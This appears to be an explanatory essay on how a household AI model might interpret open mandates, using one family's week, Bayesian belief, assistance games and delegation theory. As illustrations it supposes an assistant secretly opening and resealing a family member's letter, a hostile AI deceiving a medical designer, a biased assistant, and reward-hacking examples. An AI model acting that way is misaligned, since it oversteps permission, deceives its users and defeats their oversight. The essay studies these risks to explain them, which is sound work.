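# How a household assistant should interpret vague instructions to anticipate needs and take initiative

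## Vague instructions to a household assistant: the problem and its terms

A household assistant is an AI system that does domestic work for the people in a home. It may be a mobile robot or a software agent, which is a program with access to a family's accounts, calendar and files. Most requests to such a system name a job, such as setting the table or ordering milk, but some don't, such as "Keep an eye on what we need and take care of it." People say this kind of thing to a housekeeper or a grandparent, and it mostly works because the listener knows the family and has a fair idea where to stop. An assistant given the same instruction has to work out, with very little guidance from the words, what the speaker wants and when, and which acts she has allowed.

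One reason people give vague instructions is that giving an instruction for every action is itself work, as Patel and Chernova (2026) point out in *Robots That Take Initiative*. They cite studies of domestic work that describe the ideal helper as someone who spots needs and acts unasked. Researchers call this proactive assistance, meaning help that the assistant starts without a request for that particular act. The risk is that an assistant that empties the washing machine unasked might also give away somebody's clothes.

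### One household

Ruth and Daniel have a six-year-old son, Ben, and a robot assistant with access to the family's calendar, messages and shopping account. On Monday morning Ruth tells the assistant, "Keep an eye on what we need and take care of it," and leaves for work. She is the user, the person who gives the assistant its instructions. Daniel and Ben have given it no instructions, but its actions will affect them too.

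By Thursday evening the assistant has come across six things that might fall under her sentence.

- **Dinner.** The family eats together most evenings, at no fixed time, somewhere between half past five and eight.
- **The washing.** A finished load lies wet in the machine. By morning it will smell. One jumper in it would shrink in the dryer.
- **The bag.** A bag of clothes stands by the front door. It could be on its way to a charity shop, a tailor or a cousin.
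- **The papers.** Loose sheets cover half the dining table. They might be Ben's old drawings, or Daniel's tax return in an order that only Daniel understands.
- **The letter.** An envelope from a hospital, with Daniel's name on it, has sat unopened for four days.
- **The coat.** A guest's coat hangs over a chair in the hall. The guest is still in the house and has never given the assistant an instruction of any kind.

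Ruth mentioned none of these. The wet washing and the letter are about equally unrelated to anything she said, but most people would move the washing without hesitating and leave the letter sealed.

A robot that clears the dining table on its own judgement is mostly a case for the near future, but software agents can already act on typed requests. The best-documented home robot is NEO, a humanoid from 1X priced at $20,000 or $499 a month. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* lists folding laundry, unloading the dishwasher and watering plants among its chores, but also recounts a day-long test by *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2025 in which a person in a virtual-reality headset steered every task. The first owners get a robot that can do only basic chores alone, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*; 1X blocks cooking at the start, and for an unfamiliar job the owner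 books a session in which an employee controls the robot remotely. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged in July that the hardware still lacked the reliable autonomy that everyday chores demand. In late October, the Russian magazine Компьютерра, in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), still described NEO as a robot on sale that works under a remote operator. Software agents turn a typed request into a series of concrete actions, and an agent with access to a mailbox can open a hospital's e-mail to Daniel as easily as any other message.

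### Ambiguous, vague, underspecified

Three different things can be loose about an instruction, and everyday speech runs them together.

An ambiguous expression has more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) uses "bat" as its stock example. In Ruth's sentence, "take care of" is ambiguous because it can mean looking after a thing or dealing with it so that nobody has to think about it again. The two meanings call for opposite actions with the bag by the door.

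A vague word such as "need" may have a single meaning but no sharp boundary. A family with an empty milk carton needs milk and one with a full carton does not, but a carton one-third full is a borderline case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* adopts the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's 1902 definition, under which a statement is vague when the speaker's own habits of language are too indeterminate to settle whether she would have included certain cases, however much the listener knows.

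An underspecified instruction can be clearly worded and still leave choices open. Someone who orders filet mignon doesn't say whether it should be cooked, yet it would be a mistake for a waiter to bring it raw, though not for a butcher to hand it over that way. Ruth's instruction likewise leaves open when to serve dinner, how to dry the jumper and how much to spend.

The distinction matters when the assistant considers asking for clarification. Ruth can resolve an ambiguity by saying which meaning she had in mind, such as the shopping or the whole running of the house. But she had no answer in mind for a borderline case, such as whether a third of a carton counts as needing milk, so she would make one up on the spot and might well give a different one next week. If the instruction leaves a gap, such as when to have dinner, she may already hold a firm view (after Ben's swimming lesson, never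 before) or may never have thought about it.

Many words are unclear in more than one way. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the example of "harmful", which could refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. Even when it refers to emotional harm, it is still unclear exactly what counts.

Writers on AI use these terms less consistently than philosophers do. Monash Lens' *When can I get my new household robot?* calls "the blue mug on the table" vague if there are several blue mugs on the table, whereas philosophers would call that request underspecified. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark for long software tasks, calls a request ambiguous if it has several valid readings that each lead to a complete answer, and underspecified if it lacks a fact the agent needs to succeed. *AM-Bench* (2026) instead treats ambiguous and missing information as two kinds of underspecification.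 *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) gives the broadest definition, calling a request underspecified when its words and the available context together don't determine a single intended sequence of actions.

That last version comes closest to what a household needs, with one amendment. Every instruction leaves open thousands of choices that don't matter to the user, such as which hand lifts the plate, so an instruction is underspecified only if it leaves open choices the user cares about. Ambiguity and vagueness can both do this, and so can omission, which causes most of the trouble with Ruth's sentence. Omission is also the hardest of the three to detect. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that the competing readings of an ambiguous request are there in its words, whereas a missing detail leaves no trace, and a model can assume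 a value and carry on confidently. For example, an assistant might serve dinner at seven because most recipes assume seven.

Context makes some vague instructions clear. In *Situated Instruction Following* (Min, Puig and colleagues, 2024), "Can you bring me a cup?" probably refers to the dirty cup in the living room when the speaker is wearing rubber gloves at the kitchen sink, but it means a clean cup when the speaker is at the bathroom sink. Seeing the scene isn't enough when the right help depends on the user's habits, such as whether they keep their papers in a particular order. In *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026), scenes that look alike call for different help because the users have different habits.

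### Task instructions and open mandates

"Set the table" is a task instruction, a request for one particular thing. It may be badly underspecified, leaving out which plates to use or how many places to set, but the assistant knows what the job is and when it is finished. Ruth's sentence is an open mandate, a standing instruction that names no task and has no natural end.

Patel and Chernova draw a similar distinction formally, sorting robots into three levels by the information they have. At the lowest level, the robot has both the person's goal and how the person will pursue it. At the middle level, it has only the goal. At the top level, it has neither and must act on the current state of the home and what people have done there before. A clear task instruction belongs at the middle level. An open mandate like Ruth's belongs near the top, although she has asked for initiative and the top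 level does not require the user to say anything. Her request gives the assistant hardly more information about her goals than silence would, but it does change what the assistant may do.

An assistant can fail her in two ways. It can leave undone something she wanted, like the washing, or it can do something she did not want, like giving the clothes to charity. Patel and Chernova measure both on one scale by comparing what happens with the robot present against what would have happened in its absence. Write ΔV for the change in the value of the goals that people achieve, and ΔC for the change in cost, chiefly effort. The robot's contribution is then

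ΔV − ΔC.

A correct act raises the first term or lowers the second, while a wrong one raises the second because somebody has to undo it. A robot that never moves scores zero only if everyone behaves as if it were not there. If people rely on it, an omission can leave them worse off than having no assistant. Ruth stopped checking the washing machine on Monday because she had handed the job over to the robot, so the sour washing on Friday is a loss compared with a week without an assistant.

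The sum can also leave out a wrong of the second kind. Suppose the assistant opens Daniel's letter, reads it and reseals it so well that nobody can tell. Nobody has to spend time undoing anything, so ΔC stays at zero unless the costs include a loss of privacy. The assistant has still overstepped, which means it has acted outside what the user has permitted, whether or not harm follows.

### Beliefs about what the user wants

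Formal work on the problem assumes that the assistant does not know the user's intent, usually written θ, which is the outcome she wants when she gives the instruction. The assistant assigns a probability to each possible intent. Together, these probabilities are its belief, which it should update as evidence comes in.

Bayes' rule is the standard way to change them. In words: multiply how likely each intent was before by how well it predicts what the assistant has just seen, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. In symbols, with e for the evidence,

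P(θ | e) = P(e | θ) · P(θ) / Σ P(e | θ′) · P(θ′),

where the sum runs over all the intents θ′ on the list. Take the bag by the door, with invented numbers. The assistant looks in and sees, on top, a suit jacket with a button missing. People sometimes give such jackets away, but they often take them to a tailor.

| What the bag is for | Belief before | Chance of seeing the jacket | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
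| Charity shop | 60% | 10% | 27% |
| Tailor | 30% | 50% | 68% |
| Cousin | 10% | 10% | 5% |

One look has reversed the order of the two leading readings.

Probability alone does not tell the assistant what to do, because mistakes differ in price. Monash Lens returns to the mug: if the speaker is thirsty, almost any mug will do, but if she wants to show a friend her special one, the wrong mug is useless. Hence the second ingredient, expected value. For each act a, take its value U under each intent, weight it by the probability of that intent, and add up:

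EV(a) = Σ P(θ | e) · U(a, θ).

Before the assistant looked into the bag, the probability that it was meant for charity was 60 per cent. Suppose a correct delivery to the charity shop is worth 10, a mistaken one is worth −100 because the clothes are gone, and leaving the bag alone is worth 0. The expected value of delivery is then 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34, so delivering the bag is a bad idea even though charity is by far the most likely reading. The probability would have to exceed about 91 per cent for the trip to make sense.

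The looser an instruction is, the more widely the belief spreads. Entropy measures that spread. It is zero when one intent has all the probability and 0.69 nats (the unit of entropy used here) when two intents share it evenly. For the bag, it falls from 0.90 to 0.76 after the look at the jacket. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a test of whether language models become more uncertain as instructions get looser. The models had to place puzzle pieces by following a partner's instructions, which the researchers reworded in steps from overspecified to vague. For GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, each step towards vagueness lowered accuracy by about 21 percentage points and raised entropy by about 0.31 nats. Entropy rose more in newer models, by about 0.5 nats a step, and they held back more often. The share of turns on which they placed a piece fell by about 24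 points a step, compared with 9 for GPT-4.1. In this test, then, the belief did spread as the wording loosened, but a puzzle has a short list of pieces and places, and nobody has listed the things Ruth might need.

### The assistance game

Bayes' rule and expected value can serve an assistant with any purpose, so they don't determine what its purpose should be. The most influential formal answer to that question is *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring which goals would explain someone's behaviour, and "cooperative" means that both the person and the assistant take part. Later writers call the model an assistance game.

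The game has two players, the human H and the robot R. It also has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how actions change the state, a set Θ of possible intents, and a reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), which gives the reward for actions a^H and a^R in state s if the intent is θ. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

Play runs as follows. Chance draws a starting state and a θ from a distribution that both players know. The human sees θ and the robot does not. At every step both see the state of the world, both act, each sees what the other did, and both receive the same reward. A pair of strategies is optimal if it makes the expected total as large as possible:

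E[ Σ γ^(t−1) · R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ) ], summed over the steps t = 1, 2, … of the game.

Designers ordinarily write down a goal for a machine to pursue. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook warning that a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. In the assistance game, nobody writes down the robot's goal. Its reward is the human's reward, which depends on a θ that the robot cannot see, so it starts out uncertain about its own goal. The robot therefore gains by learning what the human wants, and the human gains by teaching it, with no extra rule needed. The robot doesn't adopt the human's desires as its own. If it infers that Ruth wants coffee in the morning, it aims for her to have coffee, not to have coffee itself. The paper also proves that an optimal pair of strategies exists that depends only on the current state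 and the robot's belief about θ, so the assistant can, in principle, forget how it came to its belief about the bag and lose nothing.

For years researchers could solve such games only for toy problems with a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) built one in Minecraft, where an assistant helps build a house without knowing which of more than 10^400 possible plans the player is following. A simulated player working alone finished about 71 per cent of the house with 200 actions. With the assistant, the pair finished about 80 per cent, and the player needed 158 actions. When the assistant had built walls too high and the human removed one block, it removed the others in the row. Real players also needed fewer actions with its help. But some household mistakes, such as giving the wrong clothes to a charity shop, are harder to undo than a wrong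 block in Minecraft, which takes one action to remove.

The game fits Ruth's household imperfectly in other ways. It has one human, while her household has three people and a guest; Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a group with competing objectives only as a topic for later work. It holds θ fixed, which is tolerable if θ describes how Ruth's wants vary with the hour and with who is hungry. It also assumes that the human knows θ, which is doubtful for borderline cases of "need", since there may be nothing for her to know. Finally, the game includes rewards but no permissions. It assigns a value to opening Daniel's letter, as it does to any other action, but as it stands it cannot represent whether Ruth's sentence allowed it.

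## Why both narrow and open-ended instructions fail

Suppose that on Monday Ruth had instead left a list that said only "dinner at seven, water the plants, empty the dishwasher". An assistant that keeps to this list will never open Daniel's letter or give away the clothes by the door. But it will also let the washing go sour in the machine, because the machine was empty when Ruth wrote the list and she didn't think of the washing.

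### What a list leaves out

She could add washing to next week's list, but next week something else will come up. The swimming lesson moves, or the freezer door won't close, or the guest turns out not to eat meat. A list covers only what she foresaw, and she often needs the most help with things she didn't foresee, since nobody has arranged to deal with them.

Writing the list is also a good part of the work. Daminger (2019), in *The Cognitive Dimension of Household Labor*, drew on 70 interviews with members of 35 couples to argue that housework has a mental side, which sociologists had mostly mentioned in passing or lumped in with the physical chores. According to Behavioral Scientist's *How Couples Share “Cognitive Labor” and Why it Matters*, each participant logged every decision outside paid work for 24 hours and then discussed the entries with the interviewer. The examples ranged from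 watching the toilet paper supply to choosing a daycare centre, and four activities recurred: anticipating a need, identifying ways to fill it, deciding among them, and monitoring the result. The sample makes it hard to generalise to same-sex couples or across racial groups, but the four activities are useful for measuring how much of the work someone hands over with a list.

When Ruth tells the assistant "dinner at seven", she has already noticed that the family will need to eat, thought about when, and settled on a time. The assistant only cooks, and Ruth will still be the one who finds out whether seven suited everybody. Patel and Chernova cite user studies in which people preferred a robot that learned their habits by watching over one that needed constant instruction. In their scheme, only a robot that works without any stated goal fully relieves the user of the mental work of delegating.

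A list of tasks can also fail because it doesn't fully specify how to carry them out. In a common AI safety example, a robot has to carry a box across a room with a vase in its path. If the robot's goal mentions only the box, it has no reason to go around the vase. The person giving the instructions didn't mention the vase because a human helper would already know to avoid it.

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) takes this to an extreme with an imaginary time machine called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner is in a wheelchair, and his elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The Pump doesn't accept English, so he identifies her with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body far from the centre. If he rules out explosions, she falls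 from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. He can keep adding exceptions, but each covers only a disaster he has already imagined. A human rescuer would need none of them, because blowing up the building would never occur to them. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

The story probably exaggerates the danger for most machines. The Pump's outcome depends on how likely each future already was, as well as on the wish. Suppose that an ordinary rescue, which leaves the mother 20 metres away, is a thousand times as likely as an explosion that throws her 100 metres, and that the chance that the Pump keeps a future is proportional to the distance. The wish makes the explosion five times as likely relative to the rescue, but the rescue is still two hundred times as likely. The Pump kills her only if the wish favours extreme distances very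 strongly. Similarly, an assistant that clears a dining table as people usually do is unlikely to do anything bizarre with Daniel's papers. It may still put them in the recycling, because that is a common thing to do with loose paper.

In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky said his point concerned how much it takes to describe what people value, and therefore what a machine would have to want. He wasn't claiming that a machine couldn't understand those values, so he thinks it misses his point to reply that present language models know very well why nobody should blow up a building to rescue someone. The distinction matters less for a household assistant that tries to act on its understanding of the user, since better understanding then prevents many literal-minded mistakes. But somebody has to build the assistant to do that, and a list of instructions won't make it do so.

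### What an open mandate lets in

Yudkowsky concludes that the only safe wish is to ask a genie that shares all your standards of judgement for whatever you should wish for. Ruth's actual instruction comes close to that wish. It covers the washing, the freezer door and everything else she didn't think of, but it also exposes the family to every mistaken belief the assistant has about them.

If the assistant is mistakenly sure that the bag of clothes by the door is for charity, the list prevents harm because the bag isn't on it. Under the open mandate, the assistant gives the clothes away by lunchtime. Suppose, hypothetically, that the assistant could act on 60 occasions a week and misjudges what the family wants on one in twenty. If a list confined it to six of those occasions, it would act on a mistake about once every three weeks, compared with three times a week under the open mandate.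 The real gap is probably wider, because the jobs on a list are the ones Ruth could describe, and an assistant is more likely to go wrong on the others. In Patel and Chernova's simulations, some earlier methods for unprompted help made more work for the user than they saved.

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when a person should hand decisions over to an AI system if she is unsure how accurate its beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and what options are open to it. She gives it an unlimited mandate, or delegates universally, if she would rather have it decide than decide herself, whatever the choice turns out to be. The paper proves that, for a sufficiently rich range of choices, this requires near-perfect agreement. If she learned exactly what the system believes and values, it would have to share any preference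 she then had between two acts.

Limited delegation requires much less. In the paper's example, a person thinks rain is as likely as not. The agent will estimate the chance at either 60 or 40 per cent. She considers it far too timid, because she is certain that it will rain if the estimate is 60 and stay dry if it is 40. She is about to be offered a bet that pays a dollar if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. Whatever the price, she does at least as well by letting the agent decide as by deciding without its estimate. But if the price is 90 cents and the agent's estimate is 60 per cent, it will turn down a bet that she would want to take after learning the estimate. Similarly, a household assistant can be too timid about doing laundry and still be worth delegating the laundry to.

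The assistant's greater reach complicates the comparison because it brings different problems. An assistant with access to Daniel's inbox has to decide what to do whenever a hospital e-mail arrives at three in the morning, a decision Ruth has never faced because she is asleep then. Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties reason ideally, which no household or language model does, and argue that opaque systems with unclear objectives make the problem harder.

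### Why better wording does not help

Ruth would struggle to word an instruction that avoids both problems. "Take care of what we need, but don't throw anything away" stops the assistant from binning the clothes, but not from giving them to a charity shop. If she adds that nothing may leave the house, the library books go overdue and the jumper can still shrink in the dryer. If she adds "use your common sense", she is relying on the assistant's judgement again. An instruction that names acts and conditions covers only what she foresaw, while one that refers to her wishes works only as well as the assistant's estimate of them. Most instructions do both and have some of each weakness.

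Economists know this problem from contracts, which are incomplete in practice because they don't specify what each party must do in every situation. The parties can't foresee every situation, and writing down even the ones they can foresee takes more time than it is worth. These contracts mostly work anyway, because law and custom supply the missing terms. When Ruth and Daniel hire a babysitter, they may agree only on an hourly rate and a bedtime. Nobody tells her to ring if Ben has a fever, or not to read the post or invite friends round, but she couldn't excuse getting any of this wrong by saying that nobody had told her.

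An instruction to an assistant is incomplete in the same way, and part of the remedy is the same. The assistant needs to know the norms that people use to fill the gaps. This is more promising than better wording because the same norms apply to every instruction. They cover the sealed letter and the guest's coat quite well, but they do little for the papers on the dining table, because no custom determines whether those are rubbish or Daniel's tax return. To tell which they are, the assistant needs to know this particular family, and it has to infer much of that from context. It will sometimes be wrong, so Ruth still has to decide how much to leave to it.

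### How much freedom: the dinner example

Dinner is a good case for working this out, because the only thing to decide is a time. Let T be the time at which Ruth would want dinner on a given evening, and to keep the numbers simple, say that it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 18:00 and 20:00. If dinner arrives at time d, the loss is

(d − T)²,

measured in hours squared. Squaring makes large errors count for more than in proportion, so that an hour out is four times as bad as half an hour.

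Consider a fixed rule first. If dinner always comes at time d, the average loss is

(d − 19)² + Var(T),

where Var(T) is the variance of Ruth's wish, a measure of how much it moves around. The first term vanishes if d is 19:00, so that is the best fixed time. For a quantity spread evenly over an interval, the variance is the width squared divided by 12, which gives 2²/12, or 1/3.

Suppose the assistant instead guesses T from the calendar and the state of the kitchen, and serves dinner then. If its errors average zero, with a standard deviation of σ hours, the average loss is σ². A standard deviation of half an hour gives a loss of 0.25, which is better than serving at seven every night. Three quarters of an hour gives 0.56, which is worse. The two approaches do equally well when σ is √(1/3) hours, or about 35 minutes.

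Ruth can also take a middle option and let the assistant choose a time within a window. Suppose its guess is always 45 minutes off, early or late with equal chance. The best window is then 18:45 to 19:15, and if the guess falls outside it, the assistant serves dinner at the nearest edge. The window helps because extreme guesses usually result from error. For example, when this assistant guesses 20:15, Ruth wants to eat at 19:30.

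| Rule | Average loss, guess 30 minutes out | Average loss, guess 45 minutes out |
|---|---|---|
| Always 19:00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Free hand | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Best window | 0.17 (18:30 to 19:30) | 0.28 (18:45 to 19:15) |
| Free hand, but the assistant moves its guess towards 19:00 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

The last row describes an assistant that adjusts for how unreliable its guesses are. If its typical error is 45 minutes, it should move only about 37 per cent of the way from 19:00 towards its guess, which beats every other rule in the table. In this example, a fixed rule wins only against an assistant that trusts its own guesses too much. This is somewhat reassuring, provided the assistant judges its own reliability correctly, but Ruth can't easily check that in the first week.

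*Delegation and Discretion* (Armstrong, 1995) proves the general version of the pattern in the table, which is that a more reliable agent should get more discretion. Its introductory example is the speed limit. A driver knows the weather, the traffic, her car and her own skill, but the government can tie the limit only to the type of road. A limit restrains reckless drivers but also slows safe drivers on clear days, so the right limit depends on how many drivers share the government's view of speed.

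In Armstrong's model, the best window always includes the choice the user would have made without help, which here is 19:00. Delegation is also likely to be useless in the model unless both sides agree on what counts as a reason for more or less of something. If an assistant took Ben's hunger as a reason to serve dinner later, a fixed dinner time would work better, however well the assistant could tell that he was hungry.

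### An assistant that leans late

Errors may also run in one direction. Suppose the assistant understands Ruth's wishes perfectly but prefers to serve b hours later than she wants, perhaps because its maker tuned it to run the oven when electricity is cheap. This is the classic problem in the economic theory of delegation. A principal hands a decision to an agent that knows more than she does and wants something slightly different. She cannot pay the agent to do what she wants, so she can only control which choices it is permitted to make.

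Bengt Holmström posed the problem in 1977. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) recounts his proof that a single range of permitted choices is optimal for the principal if the unknown quantity is evenly spread, losses grow with the square of the error, and the agent's bias is constant. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) characterises the best set of choices more generally and shows that a single range remains optimal as long as the two parties' preferences are close enough. If the agent tends to act later than the principal would like, this means letting it choose any time up to a fixed deadline.

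The best cap c follows from a condition that Ball and Gao state. The cap must be the principal's own favourite choice, averaged over the cases in which it actually stops the agent. In the dinner example the assistant wants to serve at T + b, so the cap stops it whenever T is later than c − b. Those wishes are spread evenly between c − b and 20:00, and their average is (c − b + 20)/2. Setting this equal to c gives

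c = 20 − b,

for any b between zero and one hour. An assistant that leans half an hour late should therefore have a free choice up to 19:30. The average loss is b² − (2/3)b³, which comes to 0.17, against 0.25 with no cap and 0.33 with dinner fixed at seven. If the assistant leans a full hour late, the cap falls to 19:00, the assistant pushes against it every night, and nothing is left of its freedom.

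The free range should widen when Ruth's wishes vary more. If she might want dinner at any time from 17:00 to 21:00, the same half-hour lean calls for a cap of 20:30, and the times the assistant uses span three hours instead of one. Laussel and Long (2019) prove that voters who set limits on a politician should similarly leave a wider range open when the state of the world is more uncertain.

If the assistant's lean toward serving late is merely a defect, Ruth should tell it to serve half an hour earlier than it otherwise would, and the loss drops to zero. The theory is about agents that want the later time and would adjust their behaviour to get it, which is why limits on choice are its only tool. How far present assistants resemble such agents is an open question. But a user who has just unpacked one doesn't know which way it leans, so she can't correct for it, and a cap still makes sense.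 *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) finds that a principal who doesn't know the agent's bias should set the same cap for every agent, as long as large misses hurt her sufficiently more than small ones.

Ball and Gao add the case of an agent that starts out uninformed and must make an effort to learn. If the agent's bias is small, the best rule bans the choice it would make without looking, along with nearby choices, so that staying uninformed becomes unattractive. This makes sense for a manager who would rather not read the reports. Ruth can simply tell the assistant to check the calendar before it cooks, so she doesn't need to rule out dinner in the quarter of an hour around seven to get the same result.

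### Rare, large losses

The dinner model leaves out Daniel, who may want to eat at another time. It also gives the assistant no chance to ask and assumes that Ruth always has a time in mind. Correcting any of these would change the figures. A more serious omission is the risk of dangerous mistakes. The worst outcome in the model is a badly timed dinner, but in a real kitchen, an assistant allowed to choose when to cook could turn on the hob in an empty flat.

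Take the assistant with a standard deviation of half an hour, whose free hand costs 0.25 against 0.33 for the fixed rule. Its advantage is 1/12. Now add a chance p, each evening, that the free hand leads to an accident with a cost of L, and assume that the fixed rule never does, because somebody is always home by seven. The free hand now costs

0.25 + pL,

and it loses as soon as pL exceeds 1/12. Say that the accident happens on one evening in a thousand, and that Ruth would accept a thousand ordinary dinners under the fixed rule to avoid one kitchen fire. Then L is about 333, the free hand costs 0.58, and the fixed rule wins easily. The fire would only have to be as bad as 250 such dinners for the two to come out even.

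She can't rely on experience to reveal the danger in time. After a hundred evenings, there is about a 90 per cent chance that nothing has burnt and the average loss still looks like 0.25. A rule about the hob would help, such as keeping it off while the flat is empty. A cap on the dinner hour would not, because the danger comes from cooking before anyone is home.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies how to bound the harm from an AI system when nobody knows whether it is helpful or hostile to the user. In one example, a designer must decide which patients should get a risky treatment that works for 40 per cent of them. Treating a patient scores 1 if the patient needs it and −1 if not, and leaving a patient untreated scores 0. With no further information, the best policy is to treat nobody, for an average score of 0. The designer then lets an AI system report how the need for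 treatment varies with another attribute, which splits the patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent. Suppose everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and nobody in the larger group does. A helpful system reports this, and the designer raises the average score to 0.4 by treating only the smaller group. A hostile system claims that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. The designer cannot detect the lie because it agrees with the known total of 40 per cent, so she treats only the larger group and scores −0.6.

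With more information, the system can therefore do more good or more harm. The designer can limit the harm by restricting the share of patients the system can influence. If only a quarter of patients need treatment and the attribute singles out 1 per cent of them, the system can cause wrong treatment for at most 1 per cent.

A household can borrow the idea by giving the assistant a free hand with the washing and nothing else. It needs one change, though. In Fudenberg and Liang's model every wrong treatment costs the same, so a limit on the number of cases is a limit on the harm. In a home, one mistake with the hob can outweigh a year of mistakes with the laundry, and what matters is which acts the assistant may perform on its own, more than how many. Their worst case also supposes an adversary that knows everything. A household assistant is more likely to be mistaken than malicious, so the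 bound is a cautious one. (Penalties on side effects are another way to limit the damage, with difficulties of their own.)

### Competence and permission

People may limit most of the jobs they hand out because they doubt the helper's competence outside the job, not because they mind initiative as such. On this view, Ruth would be delighted if the plumber also fixed the freezer door, but she doesn't invite him to look for other things to fix, because she expects that to go wrong. Some programmers treat AI systems the same way. They ask for five improvements to a piece of software, have the system rank them, and let it carry them out with very little input, but a person still reviews anything potentially dangerous. If this explanation is right, the limits should loosen as assistants improve.

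The dinner example supports this up to a point. As the error shrinks, the best window widens, and with no error and no lean it covers the full two hours. Rare accidents slow the process because it takes a long record to show that an assistant hardly ever causes them. That is still a question of competence.

Daniel's letter is different. Suppose the assistant knows that Ruth, after four days of looking at the envelope, wants to find out what the hospital has written. If it opens the letter and tells her, it has understood her wishes correctly but done something she had no right to ask for.

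A defender of the competence view can answer that a really competent assistant would know that Ruth, on reflection, doesn't want anybody to go behind Daniel's back. That may be true, but it makes the privacy of Daniel's post depend on Ruth's good character, and the assistant would open his letter for a wife with fewer scruples. Delegation theory doesn't help, because it assumes that the decision belongs to the principal. Ruth can let the assistant choose when to serve dinner, but the decision to open the letter is Daniel's, and he hasn't asked the assistant for anything.

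## What an assistant should serve: words, intentions, preferences or interests

That changes on Wednesday, when Daniel tells the assistant over breakfast that he wants to eat better. At nine the next evening he asks it, "Could you get me some cake?" The kitchen has half a chocolate cake left over from the weekend and a whole one that Ruth has baked for Ben's birthday on Saturday.

Daniel is now a user too, and what he eats is his own business, so this case doesn't raise the same problem as the letter. The request is hard because he seems to want two incompatible things. The assistant could go by what he said on Thursday, what he meant, what he usually eats or what would be good for him.

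### Six things an assistant could serve

Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals they should. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six candidates for those goals. The table shortens his definitions and applies each to the cake.

| What the assistant serves | Meaning | What Daniel gets |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What he tells it to do | Cake, possibly Ben's |
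| Expressed intentions | What he means by telling it | A slice of the chocolate cake |
| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour shows he prefers | Two slices, if he usually eats two |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if he were rational and informed | Perhaps a thin slice |
| Interests | What is objectively best for him | Perhaps fruit |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as a person or a society defines it | The chocolate cake, if the household thinks adults choose their own food |

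Both cakes fit Daniel's words, so an assistant that follows instructions literally has no reason to spare Ben's. The Outcome Pump was literal in the same way. Gabriel's examples are King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and a boat-racing program that scored highly by going in circles and never finished the race. He finds that hardly anyone in technical research wants AI systems to be that literal.

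To serve Daniel's intention, the assistant has to take into account that people don't cut a birthday cake two days early. Gabriel thinks grasping intentions may require a complete model of human language and the culture behind it. Current language models capture much of this, so a different objection of his now matters more, which is that people sometimes form intentions from bad information, through faulty reasoning, or to hurt somebody. Daniel, for example, may have forgotten what he said at breakfast.

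Revealed preferences are inferred from what people do, not what they say, so an assistant that followed them strictly would ignore Daniel's remark at breakfast. But his behaviour is poor evidence of what he wants. If he has eaten cake on five Thursdays running, he may love cake, or he may be too tired on Thursdays to make anything, or there may have been no fruit in the house. Many different sets of preferences would explain the same behaviour, and it doesn't show what he would want in an emergency he has never been in. Gabriel adds that people want things that harm them, hold preferences about how others should live, and lower their wishes to fit what they expect to get. Someone who grew up on cheap ready meals may never ask for anything better. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences aren't enough, although developers still rely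 on them heavily, for instance by treating a click as proof that somebody wanted the page.

Informed preferences correct for ignorance and bad reasoning, but somebody has to choose the corrections. If Daniel's unopened letter contains a worrying cholesterol result, a fully informed Daniel might turn down the cake, but neither the real Daniel nor the assistant knows what the letter says. Even full information may not prevent harmful goals. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that a perfectly rational and informed person can have any goal, including a self-destructive one. Some philosophers reply that rationality rules out worthless goals, such as spending one's life counting blades of grass, but they disagree about which goals it excludes.

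People agree more about interests. Most accept that health, security, education, friendship, self-worth and autonomy make a life go better. But these interests can conflict, as health and autonomy do in Daniel's request. Having an interest in something also doesn't give a person a right to it. If the chocolate cake had run out, a slice of Ben's might still do Daniel good, but the slice would belong to Ben.

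Gabriel prefers values, in the form of principles that combine the other candidates. His example is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which leaves people free to do as they like unless they harm someone else. An assistant following it would give Daniel his slice and protect the birthday cake. But it is hard to decide which principles to use and who gets to pick them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) also argues that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to apply, and proposes treating values as criteria that people use in choosing and that aren't merely means to something else. An assistant could then ask Daniel about a choice he is proud of, such as turning down cake last week, and learn whether he did it for his health or because he had promised Ruth.

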